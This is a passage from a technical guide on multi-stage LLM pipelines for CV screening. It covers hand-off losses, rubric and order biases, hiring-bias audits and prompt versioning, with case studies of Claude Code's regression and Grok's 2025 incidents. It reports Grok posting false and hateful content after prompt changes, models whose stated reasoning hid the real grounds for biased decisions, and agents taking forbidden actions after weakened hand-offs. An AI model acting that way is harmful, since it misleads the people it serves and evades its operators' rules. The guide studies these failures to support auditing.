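The prediction that the tax would have the same causes in newer models also failed. For Gemma-4-12B in a four-stage chain, changing the sender's instruction altered the tax on MATH-500 by only about 1 point, though the clause about relationships helped that model in the three-stage chain.

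The project began as a test of a program that would choose which stages to re-ground. A month after the experiments ended, the researchers withdrew that plan's seven main predictions without scoring them, and their data contradict five of them. They also decided how to group the tests for statistical correction only after the results were in. A loss of 40 points hardly depends on such choices, but the smaller averages deserve more caution.

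Both benchmarks are mathematical, none of the models has more than 24 billion parameters, and the paper is still under review. On a letter-joining task, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, which involved two models. Unlike a mathematics problem, a CV record with one detail missing still supports a plausible score, so the average loss may be smaller, but it is also harder to notice.

### A catalogue of failures between agents

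The tax arises even when every stage does what its prompt asks. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues cases in which something goes wrong. The researchers derived 14 types of failure from a close analysis of 150 logs, then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 logs from seven frameworks. Human annotators agreed well on the types, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The types fall into three categories, shown here with invented examples from the CV screen.

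| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| System design | The extraction prompt never mentions licences |
| Misalignment between agents | The extraction stage writes "experience: 7" for seven jobs, and the scoring stage reads it as seven years |
| Task verification | Nothing checks that the passages quoted in the record occur in the CV |

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case of poor verification in which the later stages of a sequential pipeline never checked whether the evidence they received had any substance, and the system still gave a confident probability. The catalogue helps a builder recognise such failures in logs, but finding out how much a particular hand-off harms the results requires changing it and measuring again.

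### Requirements that turn into remarks

A hand-off can mention a requirement in a way that leaves it with no effect. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented office tasks in which a missing approval should prevent an action, such as sending a document outside the company. One call reviewed the case, a second wrote the hand-off, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. The first call identified the missing approval in all 1,296 main trials.

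The last call never took a forbidden action when the hand-off passed on the reviewer's finding unchanged, but it did so in 60.8% of trials when the hand-off left the approval for someone to sort out later. Such a hand-off might mention the approval but describe it as a formality.

The researchers then repaired 64 damaged hand-offs by adding four facts: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When they left out the statement that the action must stop, the rate was 7.0%. It stayed at zero when they left out any one of the other three facts. Telling the last call to check for authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6%, but left the hand-off just as misleading for any other stage that might use it.

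These rates come from conditions designed to weaken the requirement, and the last call treated mere caveats as no obstacle, so ordinary systems may do better. The four facts are cheap to include all the same. If the extraction stage writes "forklift licence (no expiry date)", the scoring stage may simply give credit for the licence. A safer entry is:

> Do not score yet. The forklift licence has no expiry date. A recruiter must check it. Until then, answer "refer".

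### Summaries of summaries

Hand-offs also occur within one long job, when an agent's history outgrows its context and the software replaces that history with a summary. Many systems then write each new summary from the previous one. Liu (2026) measured the harm this does in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and models given a statement of the rules that short nearly always did well.

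In the basic arrangement, eight agents played one game each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next player. Other arrangements changed what the note's writer could read or what the next player received. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's mean score (out of 5) in the last four games on the ten rule sets where the basic arrangement lost most.

| What the player had | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and the latest game | 1.65 |
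| A note of the same length written from the records of all earlier games | 3.47 |
| The records themselves | 4.29 |
| Its own complete history, as a single agent playing every game | 4.24 |

The total loss is $4.24 - 1.65 = 2.59$ points. Writing notes based on other notes caused $3.47 - 1.65 = 1.82$ points of this loss, or 70%, and replacing the agent caused none of it. Picking the ten worst rule sets probably exaggerates the effect, but over all 56, notes written from the full record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

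Changing the request to the writer hardly helped. The score was 1.98 when the writer had to revise the earlier note and 1.57 when it had to keep a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open points. The clause about relationships worked in the mathematics experiment because the extraction stage's input already contained the relationships, and the stage only needed an instruction to keep them. The writers in the games were given one game and a short note, so no instruction could supply the evidence from games they were not given.

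If the firm keeps a running note on how recruiters settle referred cases, it should therefore store the cases and have the model rewrite the note from them each time. If that isn't possible, a longer note is the next best choice. At 1,500 characters, notes written from earlier notes scored 3.83.

### Losses in the code between stages

Ordinary code can also delete part of a hand-off. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examines an agent that diagnoses computer faults from system logs. The agent's code cut long tool results at a fixed number of characters, which removed whatever came last. It cut 3,827 of 11,189 results. In those, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. The cuts were unnecessary, since the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context.

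The final answers may not reveal such a loss. In a controlled test, the agent named the right fault in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, because it could find the evidence by another route. But the cut raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. On a production log where the evidence had no obvious second route, the agent succeeded in none of five runs with the cut and three of six without it. These are too few runs to show how much the cut reduces accuracy.

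If a CV record lists jobs first and licences last, a length limit would cut off the licences only for applicants with long careers. Code should shorten a record by dropping whole entries and recording that it has done so. It should also distinguish "none found" from "not checked". In another set of runs by Sehgal and colleagues, 98 of 554 workers passed on nothing, and the next stage could not distinguish this from a search that had found nothing.

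### Finding the hand-off that costs most

Suppose the firm's screen uses one model call to extract a record, another to judge which experience is relevant, and a third to decide. The builder can find the hand-off that harms the results as follows.

1. Run the strict chain, the fully re-grounded chain and a single call on the same labelled cases. The strict chain's accuracy already includes the ordinary errors that accumulate over stages, and the gain from re-grounding shows how much of the shortfall comes from missing input.

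2. Re-ground one stage at a time. If this corrects $b$ of $n$ cases and spoils $c$, the gain and its approximate standard error are

$$\text{gain} = \frac{b - c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

3. Take the stage with the largest gain and compare its input with the original CV in the cases that re-grounding corrected. The missing information may have disappeared at any earlier hand-off, so the builder should trace it back to the first record that lacks it.

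4. Rewrite that hand-off and run the strict chain again, on new cases as well as the old ones.

With invented figures for 200 cases, the results might look like this.

| Version | Corrected | Spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | – | – | 70% |
| Relevance stage sees the CV | 30 | 8 | 81% |
| Decision stage sees the CV | 14 | 8 | 73% |
| Both see the CV | 32 | 8 | 82% |

The 11-point gain at the relevance stage (standard error 3) is unlikely to be chance, but the 3-point gain at the decision stage (standard error 2.3) could well be. The relevance stage reads only the extraction record, so the builder should start by improving that record, perhaps by adding dates, tasks and reasons for gaps. If the new record brings the strict chain close to 81%, the later stages can do without the CV. If it doesn't, the relevance stage should continue to receive a copy of the CV without the name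 and the recruiter's remarks.

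## Scoring people and finding where a bias went

Even a complete and accurate record of each applicant doesn't settle how much each detail should count, such as whether six years of stock control outweigh a missing certificate. If the firm doesn't decide this, the decision is left to the scoring stage.

### From an overall impression to written criteria

The shortest scoring prompt asks for one number from 0 to 100. The model then forms an overall impression, giving different qualities different weights that nobody has written down. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated such weights for models that judge written answers. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy than to correctness. A firm that replaced one model with the other might change its hiring standards without editing its prompt.

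The alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria that often describes what earns each score. For the warehouse job, the model could give each applicant a score $s_k$ from 0 to 10 for task experience, qualifications and written communication. Code could then combine the scores with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1:

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

A recruiter can see where an applicant lost points and check this against the CV. Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions often diverged from the justifications they offered. Having code compute the total prevents one inconsistency of this kind, because the total has to agree with the criterion scores, although those scores may still be wrong.

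With a rubric, the firm exercises its judgement when it chooses, words and weights the criteria. If it includes "continuous employment", the applicant who cared for a parent loses points, even though the firm's own rules say such a gap doesn't count. As with any instruction, specific wording is safer, so "can write a delivery report that a driver will understand" is a better criterion than "strong communicator".

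*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, cites research in which detailed rubrics helped on reasoning tasks but did harm on coding tasks when they included irrelevant criteria. It also cites evidence that small changes in a rubric's wording altered models' safety verdicts on the same behaviour.

By listing criteria in the prompt, the firm only partly controls how much weight the model gives each one. In four comparisons in *JudgeProfile*, a rubric of six attributes raised judges' accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points. With the rubric, the judges' weights were 54% to 74% similar to the target weights, where 100% is a perfect match. The target covered 87 attributes, so a rubric of six could hardly have matched it exactly, but the result is a reason to ask the model for separate scores and apply the weights in code.

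### How two weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose the firm weights task experience at 50%, qualifications at 30% and written communication at 20%, then considers moving five percentage points from experience to qualifications. The totals for two invented applicants are as follows.

| | Experience | Qualifications | Communication | Total at 50/30/20 | Total at 45/35/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
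| Dana | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7.20 | 7.00 |
| Lee | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6.90 | 7.05 |

Dana leads by 3 points on experience and Lee by 4 on qualifications. If $w$ is the weight of experience and communication stays at 20%, Dana ranks higher when

$$3w > 4(0.8 - w), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad w > 0.457$$

Few managers could explain why experience should count for 50% and not 45%, yet that choice affects who gets an interview. The firm should set the weights before it sees the applicants. It can then raise and lower each weight by five percentage points, recompute the totals without further model calls, and have a recruiter review anyone whose total crosses the cutoff.

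The stated weights can also differ from how much each criterion affects the ranking. A criterion's influence is roughly its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 for experience and 3 for qualifications, weights of 50% and 30% give influences of 0.5 and 0.9, so qualifications matter almost twice as much. If everybody scores 6 for communication, its 20% weight has no effect on the ranking. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because a rubric that includes both "years of experience" and "seniority" counts a long career twice.

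### Order effects in rubrics and comparisons

A rubric usually lists its possible scores in order and describes each one. Choosing a score is then like answering a multiple-choice question, and models may favour options in certain positions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on chatbot answers, stories and summaries, rotating the five options so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A model with no preference for a position would therefore choose each position 20% of the time.

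On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time. gpt-oss-20b chose the first option more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), and gpt-oss-120b had almost no position preference. When models scored several criteria in a single prompt, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

These shifts were large enough that the order of the rubric alone changed which of several answers ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and data. Many of those answers were probably close in quality, so the figure may be lower for a varied group of applicants. But even in a varied group, a small shift can change the outcome for applicants near a cutoff.

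The remedy is to score each item under several orders of the rubric and average the scores. Xu and colleagues found that random orders worked about as well as a perfectly balanced set. Models with little positional preference improved little. For models that benefited, three orders produced about two thirds as much improvement in agreement with human raters as ten did, and five produced about 85% as much.

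*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends fixed designs instead, such as listing the highest score first, labelling scores with letters or Roman numerals, and showing an example that deserves full marks. Since different models are biased towards different positions, a fixed order that reduces bias in one model may increase it in another. Random orders are safer if the firm expects to change models.

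Order matters even more when a model compares applicants directly, as in the experiments where Roy and colleagues found that models favoured the CV they read second. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and accept the result only if the two agree. Suppose a model picks the stronger CV 80% of the time when it comes second and 45% when it comes first. If the two calls are independent, the possible outcomes are:

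- both calls pick the stronger CV: $0.80 \times 0.45 = 36\%$
- both calls pick the weaker CV: $0.20 \times 0.55 = 11\%$
- the calls disagree: $53\%$

When the calls agree, they are right 77% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a single call in random order. But more than half of the pairs remain undecided. The firm should treat those as ties or refer them to a recruiter, because accepting either answer would make the result depend on the order.

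Comparing all pairs also takes many calls. With 200 applicants there are 19,900 pairs, which takes 39,800 calls at two per pair. Scoring each applicant separately and then comparing only the ten nearest the cutoff with each other takes 290 calls, 200 for the scores and 90 for the comparisons.

Changing the order does not affect a model's preference for a style of writing. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, models favour text from their own model family even under objective criteria, and in one study they accepted wrong answers from that family at rates of up to 50%. Applicants who wrote their CVs with the firm's scoring model might therefore have an advantage, although that research was not about CVs.

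### Instructions against social bias

Many builders would add a sentence telling the model not to discriminate, and the early evidence for this approach was encouraging. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to offer someone a job or approve a loan. The study varied the person's age, gender and race to make 9,450 questions, in which "yes" was always the favourable answer.

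Their measure, the discrimination score, compares the log odds of "yes" for a group $g$ with those for a 60-year-old white man:

$$D_g = \ln\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p_g$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of "yes" for the group and for the baseline. A score of 1 would raise the probability from 50% to 73%. Without an instruction against bias, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people of other races over white men, and disfavoured people over 60.

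Two of the most effective instructions told the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should decide as if the profile no longer included personal characteristics. These brought the average score down to about 0.15, which would raise a probability of 50% to only about 54%. The decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model still gave different people different answers. But each question described a person in a single paragraph, and Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents such as CVs might give different results.

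Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested what happens when the prompt looks more like a real employer's. They gave models real IT workers' CVs with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
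- a version of Tamkin and colleagues' warning, which prohibited favouring disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them
- a request to check for hidden assumptions
- a long statement of fair-hiring principles.

The gaps between groups were close to zero in the bare test. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture taken from its careers page. With Meta's details, the average gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction when they answered only "yes" or "no".

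The effects of different parts of the prompt were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models for brief reasoning removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The largest gap, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points, and some individual combinations reached 15. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates. The gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description, so those passages were not the main cause.

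Some of the increase could be a side effect of stricter selection. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the bare test but only 40% in the realistic one, and a small preference changes more decisions when more candidates are near the threshold. In the signal-detection model used earlier for refusals, a small shift $\delta$ in the threshold between two groups produces a gap of about

$$\text{gap} \approx \delta \cdot \varphi(z(p))$$

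where $p$ is the acceptance rate and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This is about 1.8 times as large at 40% as at 87%. The same underlying preference would therefore have raised Mistral's gap from 2 points to about 3.6, which leaves most of the rise to 11 unexplained.

The realistic prompts all contained an instruction against bias, and gaps still appeared. The experiment did not measure how large the gaps would have been without these instructions. The instructions may have reduced the bias without removing it, or contributed to it by drawing attention to race and gender.

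The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent group, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams" because her government experience had given her transferable skills. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

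Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's activations directly. They estimated a direction $u$ along which activations differ between, for example, Black and white people, and the midpoint $m$ between the two groups on that direction. Each activation $v$ then became

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - m)\,u$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ extends along $u$. Every activation therefore had the same value on that direction, whichever group the CV suggested. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in the realistic tests of four open-weight models. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by half a point or less for two models, by 1.1 for Gemma-3-27B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3-12B. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have.

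These models date from 2024 and 2025, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested fourteen models, the latest released in April 2026. Each judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among large American employers. None of the later models significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

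This is good news about how models behave by default, as is the fact that Roy and colleagues found no significant surname effect in the models they tested. But the prompt in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* contained neither an instruction against bias nor a description of the company's culture, so it resembles the bare prompt with which the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair. A firm needs to test its anti-bias instruction inside the full prompt it will use, including the company description and any target for how many people to accept.

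### Following paired CVs through the stages

The most direct way to audit a system for social bias is to make two versions of each CV that differ only in markers of group membership and send both through every stage. The auditor saves the output of each stage and records whether each version advances. The two versions must not appear side by side, since real applicants rarely come in matched pairs.

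Other details in a CV can signal ethnicity and gender even when the name is removed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 neutral CVs into 4,000 versions for Singapore, suggesting four ethnicities and two genders through details such as languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Without any names, these details could still materially affect hiring outcomes. Karvonen and Marks likewise found gaps when the only marker was membership of a university's alumni network. Removing names in code is still worthwhile, but the audit should include the markers that remain.

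An auditor also needs to know how many decisions would change for reasons unrelated to the group. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, changing the name altered Llama-3.1-8B's decision in 15% of pairs, but the net gap was only 3 points because many changes favoured white names and somewhat more favoured Black names. An auditor can check for instability by running the same CV twice and by swapping one name for another from the same group. If these controls change nearly as many decisions as swapping names between groups, the model is mostly unstable rather than biased against a group.

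Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, used repeated runs in this way to study the summaries that one stage writes for another. Four older models wrote nearly a million summaries of synthetic CVs, with names that suggested eight combinations of race and gender. In each summary, three sentences reported facts from the CV and a fourth assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The factual sentences stayed largely stable when the name changed, while the assessment varied slightly more, mainly in a small number of extreme cases.

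In simulated hiring decisions, this variation led to different outcomes for identical applicants but did not consistently favour any group. An audit that compares only group averages could miss this. The CV screen should therefore keep assessments out of the extraction record, and its audit should report how many pairs received different outcomes as well as the gap between the groups.

To test whether the gap could be chance, let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the group A version succeeds, and $c$ the number in which only the group B version does. Pairs with the same outcome contain no information about the gap. McNemar's test uses

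$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 100 pairs, $b = 10$ and $c = 4$, the gap is 6 points but the value is only 1.8. With 300 pairs and the same proportions, it is 6.9. A firm that tests a few dozen pairs will probably miss a gap of this size.

### A gap that moves to another stage

An applicant passes extraction if the record documents every required qualification. Suppose the audit finds that 60% of group A versions pass and 48% of group B versions do. The scoring stage then chooses half of those that pass in each group. The firm adds an instruction against bias to a system prompt that both stages share and repeats the audit.

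| | Pass extraction (A / B) | Chosen by scoring (A / B) | Chosen overall (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% / 48% | 50% / 50% | 30% / 24% |
| After | 60% / 60% | 50% / 40% | 30% / 24% |

If the firm measures only extraction, it will conclude that the instruction worked. If it measures only the final result, it will conclude that nothing changed. The pass rates at each stage explain both observations, because the overall ratio between the groups is exactly the product of the ratios at each stage:

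$$\frac{P_B}{P_A} = \prod_k \frac{p_{B,k}}{p_{A,k}}$$

Here $p_{A,k}$ and $p_{B,k}$ are the pass rates of groups A and B at stage $k$, among those who reached it. The product was $0.8 \times 1$ before the instruction and $1 \times 0.8$ after it, so group B's chance of success remained 80% of group A's.

The scoring stage might have been biased from the start, with no opportunity for the bias to show, even if the bias seems to have moved there from extraction. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, the group B versions of 12 CVs failed extraction before the instruction was added, although their group A versions passed. In the other 48 pairs that reached scoring, the model chose 24 people from each group. It also chose 6 of the 12 group A versions whose partners were missing. Once the instruction lets those 12 group B versions through, the scoring stage rejects all of them, though it may judge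 each record exactly as it did before.

Pass rates cannot distinguish these explanations because each stage's pass rate covers only the applicants who reach it. The auditor has to run the new extraction records through the old scoring stage, including the records of applicants whom the old extraction stage would have stopped. This changes only one stage at a time. *Position is Power* did not separate its variables in this way, because it changed a statement's position and wording together.

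| Extraction prompt | Scoring prompt | Group A chosen | Group B chosen, if the bias moved | Group B chosen, if it was already there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| New | Old | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| New | New | 30% | 24% | 24% |

The middle row separates the two cases. If the old scoring prompt treats the groups equally on the new records, the new scoring prompt introduced the gap. The firm can then keep the instruction in the extraction prompt and remove it from the scoring prompt. If the old scoring prompt already produces the gap, removing the instruction from scoring won't help, and the firm has to change the scoring criteria or the records.

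The next step is to check the records, since the scoring stage receives nothing else about the applicant. A program can list the differences between the records of two paired versions, such as a name, a club or a phrase that the extraction stage uses more often for one group. Code can remove any of these details that the scoring stage doesn't need, and the firm has to say how much the rest should count.

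With real applicants, another possible explanation is that those the new extraction stage lets through are less qualified on average, so a fair scoring stage would choose fewer of them. Paired CVs rule this out because both versions have the same qualifications.

The firm can do none of this if it sees only the final ranking. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes hiring systems that combine components from several vendors, which makes it hard to isolate the source of a bias. A firm that buys extraction from one vendor and scoring from another should therefore require that it can see the output of each and submit its own records to the scoring stage.

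### Why fair stages can form an unfair system

The audit has to follow applicants through the whole system because a set of stages can be unfair together even if each is fair alone. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove several results of this kind. They mainly use a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purposes of a task must have similar chances of success. If $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the chances of two people and $D(u,v)$ is the largest difference that their qualifications justify, then

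$$|p_u - p_v| \leq D(u,v)$$

Suppose the justified difference between two applicants is 0.4, and a stage passes one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. The stage is fair by this definition. If the applicants must pass two such stages independently, their chances become 0.81 and 0.25, and the difference has grown to 0.56. In general,

$$p_u^2 - p_v^2 = (p_u - p_v)(p_u + p_v)$$

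so two stages enlarge the difference whenever $p_u + p_v$ is greater than 1. Adding a second check that is as fair as the first can therefore penalise a slightly weaker applicant far more than the firm intended. Applicants with equal chances at every stage remain equal, however, so this effect alone would not separate the two versions of a paired CV.

Equally qualified people can get different outcomes when the stages of a process use different standards. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a university that admits ten students with the same academic record. Its financial aid office then offers each of them full support with the same probability. The admissions and aid offices both treat the students alike, but only those without money need the aid to attend. A firm would create the same problem if it screened CVs fairly and then offered every successful applicant the same unpaid trial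 week.

Unfairness can also arise when two decisions compete for the same people. Suppose the firm considers everyone for a job as a warehouse supervisor, and considers only those it doesn't select for an office job. Two applicants each have a 50% chance of selection for the office job if the firm considers them for it. Their chances for the supervisor job are 80% and 20%. Their chances of an offer for the office job are then

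$$(1 - 0.8) \times 0.5 = 10\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1 - 0.2) \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

although they are equally suited to it. Dwork and Ilvento's general remedy is to choose at random which job to consider a person for, and then apply only the fair procedure for that job. This restores equal chances, but the firm will fill fewer posts from the same number of applicants. Letting people be considered for both jobs and choose between any offers would avoid the conflict altogether.

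Two unfair stages may also cancel each other out. If extraction passes group B at 80% of group A's rate and scoring passes it at 125%, the overall rates are equal. Correcting only the scoring stage would create a gap in the final result. The firm should still correct both stages, because the people wrongly rejected at extraction don't benefit from the scoring. It should introduce the corrections together.

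Equal overall rates can also conceal harm to part of a group. Dwork and Ilvento describe an advertiser that wants to show job advertisements to equal shares of men and women. Sellers of household goods outbid it for new mothers' attention, so it reaches equal shares by showing more advertisements to other women, while new mothers still see hardly any. In the CV screen, the same thing could happen to women with career gaps. The audit should therefore include pairs that combine markers, such as a woman and a man who both spent three years caring for a child, as well as pairs that differ only in a name.

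## Changing, recording and publishing a system prompt

When a firm corrects its extraction and scoring stages together, it changes two prompts it already uses to decide who gets an interview. If the results then get worse, the firm has to find out which change was responsible and return to the earlier version. Software developers do this with version control, which stores every version of a file and records who changed it, when and why. Prompts need version control too, because they can alter a product as much as code can.

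### What to store with each version

A record of a system prompt should include the model's version and settings, because the same prompt can produce different behaviour with another model, temperature or set of tools. It should also include the complete text that the model received, because many applications assemble the prompt just before each call, and code may add the date, a user profile or a forgotten block of old instructions. A firm that screens CVs with a model should attach a version number to every decision. If it later withdraws a version, it can find the applicants it assessed with that version and run their CVs again.

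Each entry also needs the reason for the change and the test results. A later editor who reads "Added after a driver started work with an expired licence" can see what could go wrong without that line.

### Removing one line at a time

In an ablation, the builder removes a line, runs the same cases again and compares the results. Small effects take many cases to detect. Suppose removing a line corrects 9% of cases and spoils 6%, so the line lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points. By the formula given earlier for re-grounding, the standard error is 2.7 points with 200 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,300 cases, the standard error is 1.1 points, and a test at the 5% level would detect the difference about 80% of the time.

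The effect of a line can also depend on the lines around it. The table shows accuracy for two invented pairs of lines, A and B.

| Lines in the prompt | Harm only in combination | Either line harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 80% |
| A only | 80% | 77% |
| B only | 80% | 77% |
| Both | 77% | 77% |

In the middle column, a builder who tests A before someone adds B will find no problem. In the last column, removing either line from the full prompt changes nothing, so an ablation of single lines clears both. If $Q$ is the accuracy with the lines named in its subscript, the interaction between them is

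$$I = Q_{AB} - Q_A - Q_B + Q_{\text{neither}}$$

which is -3 points in the middle column and +3 in the last. Testing every combination of 20 lines would take more than a million versions. A practical compromise is to remove each line separately and then remove related lines as a group, such as everything about tone.

As with personas, a line can affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it, so the test cases should cover more than its subject.

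### Releasing a change and taking it back

Most products can give a new prompt to a small random share of users while everyone else keeps the old one. Running both versions at once is better than comparing this week with last week, because the model or the users may have changed. A firm screening CVs shouldn't do this with real decisions, because applicants for the same job would face different rules. It can instead run both versions on every CV but base its decisions on the old one until the comparison is complete.

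A rare failure may still appear only after release. If a prompt causes an unacceptable reply with probability $r$, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ independent replies is

$$P = 1 - (1-r)^n$$

If one reply in 10,000 is bad, a test of 1,000 replies has only a 10% chance of finding a bad one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 replies. Because tests can miss rare failures, the builder should keep the previous version ready, including its code and settings, and agree in advance what would trigger a return to it. Going back does not fix notes and summaries the bad version has already written, so the builder has to delete or rewrite those separately.

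### The length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, got worse for some users in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes caused the decline.

| Change | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts |
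| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less text |

Anthropic added the length limits when it released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be verbose. The new line instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks and found no loss in quality. Later, while investigating complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line four days after the release.

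The limit on text between tool calls may have done more harm than the limit on final replies. An agent can use the text it writes between calls to work out what to do next, and the 25-word limit had no exception for difficult tasks. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems. But the published figure covers both limits together, so it doesn't show which did more harm.

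The figure also comes without a number of tasks or a margin of error. A company that runs many evaluations will see some scores fall by chance, although a drop in two models makes chance less likely. Removing the line was sensible even on this evidence, since its only benefit was shorter text. Anthropic adds that the line caused the harm in combination with other prompt changes. The earlier tests may therefore have missed the problem because they covered too few kinds of task, because the other changes were not yet in place, or both.

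### Why the causes were hard to separate

The change to reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. Most people stayed on the medium default even after the company added notices and a visible selector to show that they could choose a higher setting.

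The deletion of old reasoning was a programming error. When a session had been idle for over an hour, the code was supposed to clear the earlier reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn. The agent therefore continued to edit files without a record of why it had made its previous edits, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. The error had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test.

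Each change affected different sessions at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. A severe fault in a small group of sessions barely changes the average. If a bug lowers the success rate from 80% to 40% in 4% of sessions (invented figures), the overall rate falls by only 1.6 points. Someone would have to compare resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones to see the 40-point gap. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the actual bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

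Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will continue to ablate individual lines, restrict model-specific instructions to the model they were written for, and gradually release any change that might reduce quality. More of its staff will also use the same build as the public, so that internal experiments are less likely to hide a fault.

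### Grok in May and July 2025

The xAI chatbot Grok replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it. On 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to its system prompt, dictating a response on a political topic. Grok then brought up unfounded claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* The change had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The company promised tighter review and published Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone can follow changes to them.

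In early July, xAI added lines to the published prompt that told Grok to assume subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Czopek dates the change to the holiday weekend of 4 July, while *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates it to the following Monday. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI took it offline.

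xAI blamed a different set of instructions. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had added outdated instructions to Grok's input. xAI ran ablations and named three lines as the main culprits. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to voice unethical opinions to engage users and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

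The line about tone would probably pass a test on ordinary posts, where matching the tone means being friendly or brief. In a thread full of hate speech, following the same line means writing more hate speech. A test for a public chatbot therefore has to include hostile threads.

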